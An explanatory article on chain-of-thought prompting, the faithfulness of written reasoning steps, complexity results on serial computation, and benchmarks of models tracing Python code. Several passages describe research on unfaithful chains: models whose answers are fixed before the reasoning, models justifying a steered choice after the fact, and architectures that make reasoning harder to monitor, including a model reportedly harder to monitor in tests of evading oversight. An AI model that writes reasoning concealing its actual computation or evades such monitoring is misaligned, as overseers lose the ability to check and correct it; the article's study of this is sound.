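# Chain-of-thought prompting and the gap between written steps and actual computation

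## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and what would make its steps faithful?

Chain-of-thought prompting means prompting a large language model to write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before it answers. A user can include an instruction such as "think step by step" or worked examples for the model to imitate. A model often solves arithmetic, logic and other multi-step problems more accurately when it writes a chain of thought than when it answers immediately.

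The chain also reads like an explanation of the answer, and many researchers treat it as one. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, used the language model GPT-4o to classify them, and estimated that 21.7% had central claims that depended on the chain reflecting the model's internal computation. But a model can write steps that are wrong, have no effect on its answer, or bear little resemblance to what its network computed.

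### Tokens and forward passes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. This computation is called a forward pass. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, a type of network in which every forward pass goes through the same number of layers, whether the input is a page of algebra or 2 + 2. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. Software then picks one token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again on the result.

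A model's written steps can take part in its computation because the text it writes becomes input to later forward passes. Once it has written that two cans of three tennis balls make 6, every later pass receives the 6 as input, as if the user had typed it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the chain as a working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Inside a Transformer, results move only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can get back to an early layer only through written text. But later passes don't have to rely on the 6. Their input also includes the original question, and they may work from that instead.

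### From worked examples to reasoning models

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the technique its name. It builds on few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one. The solved problems usually give only the answer, but Wei and colleagues put reasoning before it. For example, Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 balls each is 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11. In the new problem, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt gave only the answer to the solved problem, but when it included the reasoning, the model wrote that 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

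Eight worked examples in the prompt raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and often did worse than when the examples gave only answers. Wei and colleagues also tested why the chains helped. Accuracy stayed close to the answer-only level when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or wrote the reasoning after the answer. So neither extra tokens alone nor the mere presence of worked reasoning in the prompt explained the gain.

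A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, then fed the question and the model's response back in with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". With an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Prompts with eight worked examples scored higher, at 93.0% and 48.7%. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the instruction lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern after analysing over 100 papers and running 14 models on 20 datasets, with large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic.

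These figures are now out of date because developers have since trained models to write a chain of thought without being asked. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1, an early reasoning model that writes a long chain and was trained by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of chain that led to rewarded answers more likely. On a 2024 competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users saw only a model-generated summary of the chain. OpenAI thought the hidden text might let people monitor the model's thinking, "assuming it is faithful and legible".

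Korbak and colleagues distinguish the steps an ordinary model writes on request from those a reasoning model writes. An ordinary model's steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. In the simplest case, training a reasoning model rewards only the final answer, so it shapes the steps by whether they help reach that answer. This makes the steps more likely to contribute to the answer, but it doesn't reward them for accurately describing the model's computation.

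Asking a reasoning model to think step by step adds little. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put 198 doctoral-level science questions to eight models, 25 times under each condition. Asking for steps improved the average score of non-reasoning models by 4.4% to 13.5% over a direct answer. Two reasoning models gained about 3% and a third lost 3.3%, while their responses took 20% to 80% longer. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent frontier models can also do more without a chain of thought, which is already casting doubt on the future of monitoring them by reading one.

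### Code tracing and a small program

Code tracing, which means working out line by line what a program does on a given input, was among the first uses of written steps, about a month before the name "chain of thought" appeared. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) let models write intermediate results into a "scratchpad", first for long addition and polynomials and then for Python programs. For programs, the model had to reproduce each line of code in the order in which it ran and, after each line, give the values of all local variables. Those values and the current position in the code make up the program state. The alternative was to predict the output directly from the program and its input.

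On short artificial programs, a 137-billion-parameter model with three examples in its prompt got 11% of outputs right when it answered directly and 26.5% when it traced the program. (Nye and colleagues had to loosen the scoring of the traces because the model kept storing the final value under the wrong variable name.) Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised these figures to 20% and 41.5%. Programs written by people were harder. With only 374 training problems, tracing solved 5.1% of the test tasks, compared with 10.3% for answering directly. Tracing reached 26.6% only after training on a much larger supply of traces and single executed lines.

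Nye and colleagues also checked the traces against the real execution. Their best model gave the right output for 46.0% of individual inputs and an exactly right trace for 41.9%. For the model trained on the small set, the figures were 24.6% and 6.7%. Exact match is a strict standard, since one wrong value makes the whole trace count as wrong. Even so, most of the weaker model's correct outputs came at the end of a trace that contained a mistake.

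Here is a program of about the same size as their artificial ones.

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > total:
            total = total + x
        else:
            total = total - 1
    return total % 5
```

The variable `total` starts at 0. For each number `x` in the list, the program adds `x` if it is greater than `total` and otherwise subtracts 1. At the end it returns `total` modulo 5, the remainder after division by 5. On the list [3, 5, 4, 9] the run goes like this:

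| x | Is x greater than total? | What happens | total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 > 0, yes | add 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 > 3, yes | add 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 > 8, no | subtract 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 > 7, yes | add 9 | 16 |

Dividing 16 by 5 leaves 1, so the output is 1. (False steps can end in 1 as well.)

Readers can check this table by having the Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, record the program's state as it runs. Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) collected training data this way in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*. A programmer registers a recording function with `sys.settrace`, and Python calls it at each new line with the current source line and the local variables. Debuggers use the same mechanism. A program like this one has only one correct sequence of states for a given input, but few other kinds of reasoning come with such a record. There is no official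 list of correct intermediate states for a chain of thought about a diagnosis or a legal case, and a word problem usually has several good solutions.

### Plausible, valid, causally used, faithful

A step is plausible if it looks right to a reader. Wei and colleagues asked a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM how many 6-inch pieces could be cut from a 4-foot wire. The model wrote that this gave 4 * 6 = 24 pieces. The sentence is fluent and the multiplication is correct, so someone reading quickly could let it pass. But the model had mixed up feet and inches, and the right answer is 8.

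A step is valid if it is correct by the rules of the task, regardless of what a reader thinks of it. In the program above, "4 is not greater than 8, so total becomes 7" is valid because Python's rules give that result. Wei and colleagues checked validity by hand for 50 word problems that LaMDA, another Google model, had answered correctly. The reasoning was sound in 48, and in the other two the model had reached the right number by coincidence. This check compares the text with the problem, so it doesn't show how the network arrived at the number.

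A written step is causally used if changing or removing it would change the model's answer. Suppose someone stops the trace after the third number and changes the written 7 to 10. A model that works from the written value will find that 9 is not greater than 10, subtract 1 to get 9, and answer 4. If it still answers 1, it was not using the written 7. Researchers have built a set of related tests on edits of this kind.

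A chain is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. For the trace above to be faithful, the network must have compared 4 with 8 and carried 7 forward to the comparison with 9. The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations predates chain-of-thought prompting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, applied it to explanations of language systems in general. They gave the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but does not reflect how the program reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

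Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judges cannot measure faithfulness by reading explanations. Judges who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Marking explanations against correct answers also fails, because a wrong prediction has a faithful explanation too. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and called an explanation that is strictly faithful everywhere a "unicorn", because any explanation simplifies.

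Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to include the factors that were causally important and a correct description of how they led to the answer, but not every internal computation. This is stricter than requiring only that the written steps affect the answer. In one of their examples, a prompt about the perimeter of a triangle contains the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The model copies 32 into its last step and answers 32 without mentioning the hint. The written 32 may well have determined the answer, but the reader can't tell from the chain where it came from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the same distinction more formally: a chain can be necessary for the answer and still omit information from the prompt that mattered, and it can contain enough to determine the answer without having caused it.

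Faithfulness is easy to confuse with validity. Barez, Wu and colleagues conflated the two in the July 2025 version of their paper, where they called an explanation faithful only if it was both procedurally correct and an accurate reflection of the model's decision process. In the November 2026 version, they still list soundness among the criteria but do not strictly require it, since the model can itself reason incorrectly. The later wording is more useful. If the network behind the wire problem really did multiply 4 by 6, its chain was a faithful report of a bad computation, and very helpful to anyone trying to find the fault. A definition that required correctness would class that chain as unfaithful.

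A chain can also be valid but come too late to influence the answer. Wei and colleagues produced this case on purpose by having models answer first and reason afterwards. It is harder to detect when the answer comes at the end, as it usually does. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict the final answer from part of the chain. They also used early answering, which means cutting the chain short and making the model answer at once. On questions that mostly call for recall, both methods predicted the final answer well from near the start of the chain, long before another model could predict it from the text. On hard science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more nearly together,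 as one would expect if the model needed the steps.

However, a successful probe might be detecting either the final answer or the candidate that the model is just about to write, a distinction that *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models choosing whether to call an external tool, and could in some cases read the choice from the activations before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations along the direction that encoded the choice, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new choice in its chain of thought.

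A Python interpreter can check whether each line of a written trace is correct, for example by confirming that `total` was 8 when the program reached the number 4. It can't show whether the model used those lines to reach its output, because it records Python's run, not the computation in the model's activations. Two models could both write the correct values 3, 8, 7, 16, even if one used each value to work out the next and the other's output was already fixed some other way.

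## Why does writing out steps help a language model compute?

A Transformer does a lot of arithmetic in one forward pass, but most of it happens in parallel, meaning at the same time. Each layer processes all the input tokens at once, and only the layers have to run in order, or serially. So in a network with 60 layers, a result can go through at most 60 stages, however long the input is.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the number of layers limits how many serial steps a model can take when it answers directly, and that writing T tokens raises the limit to about T. Writing a token gets around the limit because the next forward pass can start from a result that took the previous pass all its layers to compute. The number of layers in a network is fixed, but T can grow with the problem.

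### Five objects and a list of swaps

Put five objects, A to E, in places 1 to 5, and then swap the contents of two places at a time. A model that writes down the arrangement after each swap might produce this:

| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| places 2 and 5 | C E A D B |
| places 3 and 4 | C E D A B |
| places 1 and 2 | E C D A B |
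| places 4 and 5 | E C D B A |
| places 2 and 4 | E B D C A |

Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap. A list of 1,000 swaps needs 1,000 rows, but the last row takes no more work than the first.

To answer in one pass, the network has to get from the list of swaps to E B D C A without writing anything in between. It could spend a layer or two on each swap, but a long list would use up its layers. It is faster to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, all at the same time. In this first round, the network works out that the first two swaps turn A B C D E into C E A D B. The middle two, taken alone, would turn A B C D E into B A D C E, and the last two would turn it into A E C B D. In the second round, the network applies the middle rearrangement to C E A D B and gets E C D A B. In the third, it applies the last rearrangement and gets E B D C A.

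Six swaps therefore take three rounds, and each doubling of the list adds one more, so a thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The network has a fixed number of layers, so beyond some list length it needs either a better method or a chain of thought. Nobody has found a method that works in a fixed number of rounds with a network of reasonable size, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

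Li and colleagues trained small Transformers from scratch on this kind of task. Without a chain, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one number out of five. Models trained to write the intermediate arrangements solved the task, even though a chain counted as correct only if every token in it was right. A third group was trained to predict the intermediate arrangements but could not write them out before answering. These models didn't solve the task well either, so the chain's benefit did not come only from the extra information it supplied during training. The order of the swaps is crucial here. On addition modulo 7, where order makes no difference, even shallow networks in the third group did well on lists of moderate length.

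Updating variables in a program is the same kind of work. A swap corresponds to the Python line `a, b = b, a`, and an arrangement is a program state with five variables. In the program that adds or subtracts depending on whether `x > total`, each update also depends on the one before. The list [3, 5, 4, 9] gives 1, but after swapping the first two numbers, `total` goes through 5, 4, 3 and 12, and the output is 2. A network that only added up the numbers would miss the difference. Loops make the problem worse because a three-line program can run for a million steps.

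### How much a longer chain adds

Complexity theorists study parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that work on 0s and 1s. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through between input and output. The classes below all limit the number of gates to a polynomial in the input length n, meaning it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³.

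- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. An AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These let a circuit count.
- NC1 allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes at most two inputs. Combining swaps in pairs is an NC1 method.

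Every problem in AC0 is also in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, started from their earlier proof that a Transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC0. The reason is that a layer mostly adds, multiplies and divides numbers with few digits. Circuits with majority gates can do this in fixed depth, and stacking a fixed number of layers still gives a fixed depth. They then worked out what a model gains from a chain, depending on how the chain's length grows with the input:

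| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, which need memory proportional to log n at most |
| Proportional to n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

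A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. The swap task fits this description, with one state for each of the 120 possible arrangements. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof for chains of length n works much like the table of swaps. At each step, the model's latest input is the current state, which it has just written. Attention, the part of a Transformer that brings in information from other tokens, fetches the next symbol of the original input. A later part of the layer looks up which state follows, and the model writes it.

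With a polynomial chain, a Transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the Transformer writes records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read a cell of the tape, the Transformer looks for the most recent change to that cell, just as someone tracing code can find the value of `total` by looking for the last line that changed it. A polynomial chain can't take the Transformer beyond P, because an ordinary computer can imitate the Transformer and its chain in polynomial time.

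Li and colleagues reached a similar result with circuits. Their model writes one gate's output at a time, so T tokens are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. Chains of polynomial length therefore cover P/poly, a class broader than P because it allows a different circuit for each input length.

Very short chains add little or nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether a chain of about log n tokens might help somewhat, but Li and colleagues showed that such a chain doesn't take a model beyond TC0 if the model uses a simple fixed-point number format. If a chain has 10 tokens, each either 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) applies the same argument to chains with any fixed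 alphabet.

### The unproved assumption

The conclusion that one forward pass can't follow the five objects through a long list depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Li and colleagues rely on a 1986 theorem by David Barrington, which shows that following five objects through a list of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC1. If a fixed-depth circuit with majority gates could do it, the two classes would be the same, and one pass might be enough.

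Written steps definitely add power for some networks, whether or not the conjecture is true. Li and colleagues also analysed networks that round every result to a fixed number of digits, which is closer to how real ones work. A single pass of such a network can compute only what AC0 circuits can, and those circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s. A model with a chain can do this by writing, after each symbol, whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even.

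Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long certain search problems take. In November 2026, both companies also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Lance Fortnow (2026) explained in the Computational Complexity post *VP ≠ VNP* that this proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

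The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ still appears to be unproved as of December 2026. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) calls it a central open problem to prove that explicit problems need more than polynomial-size TC0 circuits. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds* (October 2026) still had to assume that TC0 doesn't contain all of NL, a class that includes NC1. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would have made that assumption unnecessary.

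### From possible chains to trained models

The results about what chains add are existence proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a network that writes a useful chain, but they noted that a trained model might not learn to write one. Their network's architecture is also slightly unusual. The limits on direct answers apply more readily to trained models, because training can't give a network an ability that no setting of its weights would provide.

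*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to study trained models. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. Replacing a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's contents, such as a restatement of the question, limits the model's accuracy to that ceiling. For A5, a set of 60 of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, the paper puts the ceiling at the level of guessing. This claim also needs an assumption, because proving it outright for TC0 circuits would prove that TC0 and NC1 differ.

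The experiments by He and colleagues matched the prediction. Small Transformers trained to write the running result solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 rearrangements, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain. Networks trained without a chain did well only on short lists, though those with more layers could handle longer ones. This shows that training can produce a useful chain, but the task was artificial and the right intermediate steps were obvious. A language model facing an unfamiliar problem has to work out which steps to write.

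The theorems apply to inputs of growing length, so they don't predict where a particular model will fail. A large model may well handle six swaps in one pass. Unless a stronger result is proved, the theorems also concern only the hardest inputs, so a model could get most ordinary inputs right without a chain of thought even if it can't solve some others.

Nor do the proofs require the words in the chain to mean what a reader takes them to mean. A model could write "blue" for C B A D E and "seven" for C E A D B. As long as each of the 120 arrangements had its own word, the chain would help the model just as much, but nobody else could follow it. He and colleagues note that their results don't require a faithful or readable chain. (In some experiments, even filler tokens have reproduced part of the gain from a chain.)

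The theory fits the evidence on prompting fairly well. Sprague and colleagues found that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, asking for steps made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Most of the benefit came from carrying out calculations and other symbolic operations, which a dedicated solver program did even better. Recalling a fact probably takes few serial steps, so writing out steps helps less.

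That work mostly concerned models that write steps on request. Reasoning models write a chain even when nobody asks for one, so the small gains that Meincke and colleagues found from asking these models for steps don't show that chains matter little. In a study by He and colleagues, erasing the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on MATH-500 and AIME, two sets of competition mathematics problems. Some of that loss may occur because these models learned to answer after a long chain and do badly without one, even on problems that a single pass could solve. Nobody knows how many such problems these benchmarks contain.

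### Serial steps without text

A model can also take more serial steps without writing anything. In a looped Transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, the activations go through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Running ten layers six times gives 60 serial steps but requires storing the weights of only ten layers.

Looping suits the swap problem. If each loop can do one round of combining, ten loops are enough for 1,000 swaps, whereas the written method requires writing out 1,000 arrangements. A longer list needs more loops, however. If the number of loops has a fixed maximum, looping increases the model's depth by at most a fixed factor, so the model remains within TC0.

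Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI used this method in part of its Astra model's architecture, and that AI safety experts worried it would hasten the day when people can no longer monitor what AI agents are thinking. The news outlet The Information had reported on it a few days earlier. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post about that article, The Information compared the method to a recurrent-depth model that Geiping and colleagues described in 2025.

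OpenAI responded in a blog post that it had limited its use of looping to keep the chain of thought legible and planned extra monitoring, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI's upcoming Astra model uses a looping technique* (2026). When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious, but said that Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. None of this establishes that looping caused the decline.

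The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubted part of The Information's account. He argued that reusing layers doesn't stop a model from writing a chain, and that it adds hidden computation before each token just as ordinary layers do. A looped model might need fewer written steps, but so might a larger model without loops. This agrees with the theory, in which any extra depth lets a model solve somewhat longer problems before it has to write something down. OpenAI's limit on looping therefore matters more than the presence of loops, because a model that can take only a limited number of serial steps between tokens has to do the rest of a long computation in its text.

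## How well do models trace code, and where do their traces go wrong?

A model that writes down the program state after every line can in principle follow a program through a very long run, but it has to get every line right. Researchers measure how often it does by comparing its answers and traces with real runs of the program.

### Scoring outputs and traces

The usual test is output prediction, in which a model receives a program and an input and must state the output without running the code. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) scores each answer by putting it into a Python assertion. For the small program that adds or subtracts depending on `total`, an answer of 1 would give `assert f([3, 5, 4, 9]) == 1`, which passes if the function returns 1 and raises an error otherwise.

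This method checks only the answer. To check the steps, researchers have the model write out the run in a fixed format and compare it with a recording of the real one. Beger and Dutta (2025), in *CoCoNUT*, used the numbers of the executed lines. If the `def` line of the small program is line 1, the correct trace for [3, 5, 4, 9] is:

2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 7, 3, 4, 5, 3, 8

Line 3 is the `for` line, which Python visits once for each number and once more to find that the list has ended. Line 6 never appears because it contains only `else:`, which Python doesn't execute as a step. A model that added a 6 before the 7 but got everything else right would score zero for exact match. Beger and Dutta therefore also calculated a similarity score, 2M / (A + B), where A and B are the lengths of the two traces and M is the number of entries in matching stretches. The trace with the extra 6 would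 score 2 × 15 / (15 + 16), or 0.97.

In *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025), each step of a trace gives the line number and, if the line changed a variable, the variable's name and new value. A trace counts as correct only if every step matches. Sun and colleagues also counted how many steps a model got right before its first error, ignoring later steps because a model that has taken a wrong branch is tracing a different run.

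### Early results

CRUXEval contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Gu and colleagues used a language model to generate a much larger set, then removed functions with difficult arithmetic. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve mentally in about a minute. In January 2024, GPT-4 predicted 63% of outputs correctly when answering directly and 81% with a chain of thought.

Some of GPT-4's mistakes were on very simple code. One function takes a five-item list and appends to it the item fourth from the end, then the item third from the end, then the second from the end, then the last. Each append moves the end of the list and so changes which item is next, so for [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] the correct output is [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]. GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], which would be right if the positions referred to the original list.

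*Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2024) found signs that models sometimes recognised a program instead of tracing it. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was asked to trace sorting algorithms on lists of 40 numbers, it wrote much less than it did for shorter lists and simply gave the sorted list. It was often right, since numbers can be sorted without following the given algorithm. The researchers then made small changes to familiar programs, such as altering one that computes Fibonacci numbers so that it computed a related sequence, the Padovan numbers. The changes didn't make the programs longer or slower, but GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and LLaMA3-70B all did significantly worse on the new versions.

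La Malfa and colleagues also prompted the model to simulate the program one instruction at a time and report the trace after each iteration. This nearly always helped on the altered programs. It improved GPT-4's performance on code without loops but worsened it on nested loops, where GPT-4 had been doing well by spotting a pattern in the results without working through the iterations.

CoCoNUT, from early 2025, tested tracing on solutions to HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python problems for testing code writing. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, traced every test input correctly for 47.0% of the tasks. With a prompt to think step by step, its score rose only to 47.2%, and GPT-4o's fell from 21.2% to 16.8%. The prompt may have added little because the direct answer, a list of executed lines, is already a series of written steps. The list leaves out the variables' values, though, which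 a model needs to determine which branch the program takes.

These scores somewhat understate how well the models followed the code. Beger and Dutta inspected 90 traces by hand and found that 20% went wrong over conventions, such as whether to list an `else` line. But with direct prompting, Gemini's accuracy fell from 93.8% on traces of up to three lines to 2.0% on traces of more than 40, and conventions don't explain that drop.

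Skill at writing code was a poor predictor of skill at tracing it. Llama 3.1 70B solved about 80% of the HumanEval problems but fully traced only 25.5% of the official solutions. Problems that were hard for it to solve were not especially likely to be hard for it to trace.

### What goes wrong in a reasoning model's trace

Reasoning models did much better by the end of 2025. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on 427 Python programs. Of these, 164 came from an extended version of HumanEval, and 263 were solutions to medium or hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. The programs were still short, averaging 8 lines in the first group and 12 in the second.

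Each program had 12 inputs. Five were ordinary and five were edge cases, such as an empty string or the largest number allowed. The last two were invalid, and the model had to recognise that they would cause an error. In all, the four models made 20,496 predictions.

Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98%, depending on the model, the source of the program and the type of input. Overall, models got about 8% of predictions wrong, failing on 5.9% of ordinary inputs and 10.8% of edge cases. The source of the program made little difference on edge cases, where the failure rate was 10.6% for HumanEval programs and 10.9% for the harder LiveCodeBench ones.

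(Abdollahi and colleagues name the OpenAI model inconsistently. It is o4-mini in the abstract and the description of the method, but GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini in some of the results. They almost certainly used o4-mini, because they set out to test only reasoning models and GPT-4o isn't one.)

For every wrong prediction, three of the researchers independently looked for the statement where the trace first departed from the real run and for why the trace as a whole had failed. Three others reviewed their labels, and the group then sorted the failures into nine kinds. The shares below combine the paper's counts for ordinary inputs and edge cases.

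| Kind of mistake | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 48% | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 |
| Indexing | 9% | Going through a range of numbers in the wrong direction |
| Misreported output | 8% | Miscopying a correct result into the answer |
| Skipped statements | 8% | Leaving out updates to a value inside a loop |
| Missing checks | 7% | Treating 2639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
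| Misread input | 7% | Getting the length of the input wrong |
| Control flow | 6% | Judging two different characters in a string to be equal |
| Built-in functions | 4% | Giving the wrong result for a standard hash function |
| Hallucination | 2% | Predicting a time-out for a program that was only slow |

Just over half of the traces first went wrong at a basic statement, such as an assignment or an arithmetic update, rather than at a loop or a condition. The errors were mostly in carrying out the code, not in interpreting it. When Gemini got 9 instead of 8 in the sum above, the later values that depended on it were also wrong.

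Other mistakes came from misunderstanding the code. One program contained a loop over `range(-11, 0, -1)`, which starts at -11, counts down by 1 and stops before reaching 0. Since -11 is already below 0, the range is empty and the loop never runs. Claude read it as -11, -10 and so on up to -1, and traced a loop that ran eleven times. That sequence looks natural, so this is a good example of a step that is plausible but not valid.

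A model can also trace a program correctly but give the wrong final answer. Gemini worked through one program accurately and reached the correct string, "aaayyyaba", but gave its answer as "aaayyyaab". These errors were especially common on edge cases for the HumanEval programs, where they made up about one in seven failures.

Abdollahi and colleagues examined a trace only if its output was wrong, because they assumed that a wrong output probably reflected a flaw in the reasoning. The study therefore can't show how often a right output followed a wrong trace, and its nine shares describe only failed predictions.

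The researchers also tried a calculator-style aid on 439 of the computation errors. For each error, they wrote and ran a short Python expression for the calculation the model had got wrong. They then gave the model the correct part of its own chain and the verified result, and told it to finish the trace. This fixed 258 of the errors, which the paper gives as 58%. In the rest, the model didn't use the number properly, made a different mistake later, or had other reasoning problems that a correct number couldn't solve.

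This probably overstates how much a calculator would help a model working alone. People had already found the faulty step and written the right expression for it, but a model with a calculator would have to decide when to use it. Some of the models might also have got the answer right by trying again, and the experiment had no control group to measure that.

### How small errors add up

Even a low error rate matters in a long trace. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, regardless of what happened before, it has about a 98% chance of getting two steps right, but only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 steps right. In general, if the chance of an error at each step is δ, the chance of getting all k steps right is (1 − δ)^k.

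| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all right | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Making errors ten times rarer lets a model go about ten times as far with the same chance of success.

L0-Bench is well suited to comparing this formula with real traces. Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA generated programs in a very simple version of Python. The programs add, subtract, test whether two numbers are equal, and add or remove items at the end of a list. Input numbers go no higher than 10. Each prompt also included four correct traces of the same program on other inputs to show the model what to do. There were 500 examples at each of four lengths, averaging 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps.

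If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a model's score on the shortest traces would predict its score on the longest. The table compares that prediction with the scores Sun and colleagues reported in 2025.

| Model | Traces of about 13 steps | Prediction for 246 steps | Actual result for about 246 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.8% | 6% | 69.0% |
| o1 | 96.6% | 52% | 82.6% |
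| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 70% | 77.0% |
| o3-mini | 98.8% | 80% | 30.0% |

The prediction uses average lengths and is only approximate, but that can't account for differences as large as those for GPT-4o and o3-mini. All four models got worse as the traces got longer, but the formula doesn't accurately describe how much worse.

One reason is that errors cluster in particular programs. If a model makes no mistakes on half of all programs and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, its average is still 99% per step, but it will complete 57% of 100-step traces, not the 37% expected if errors were spread evenly. GPT-4o's results seem to fit this pattern. It failed on one short program in seven, yet completed more than two thirds of the longest traces.

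A misunderstanding can also cause the same error every time a certain situation comes up. Sun and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o and o3-mini often left out the last check of a `while` condition, the one that ends the loop, even though the examples in the prompt included it. This omission doesn't affect programs without loops, but it can put an error in nearly every trace of a program that has one. This could explain why o3-mini did so well on short traces and so badly on long ones.

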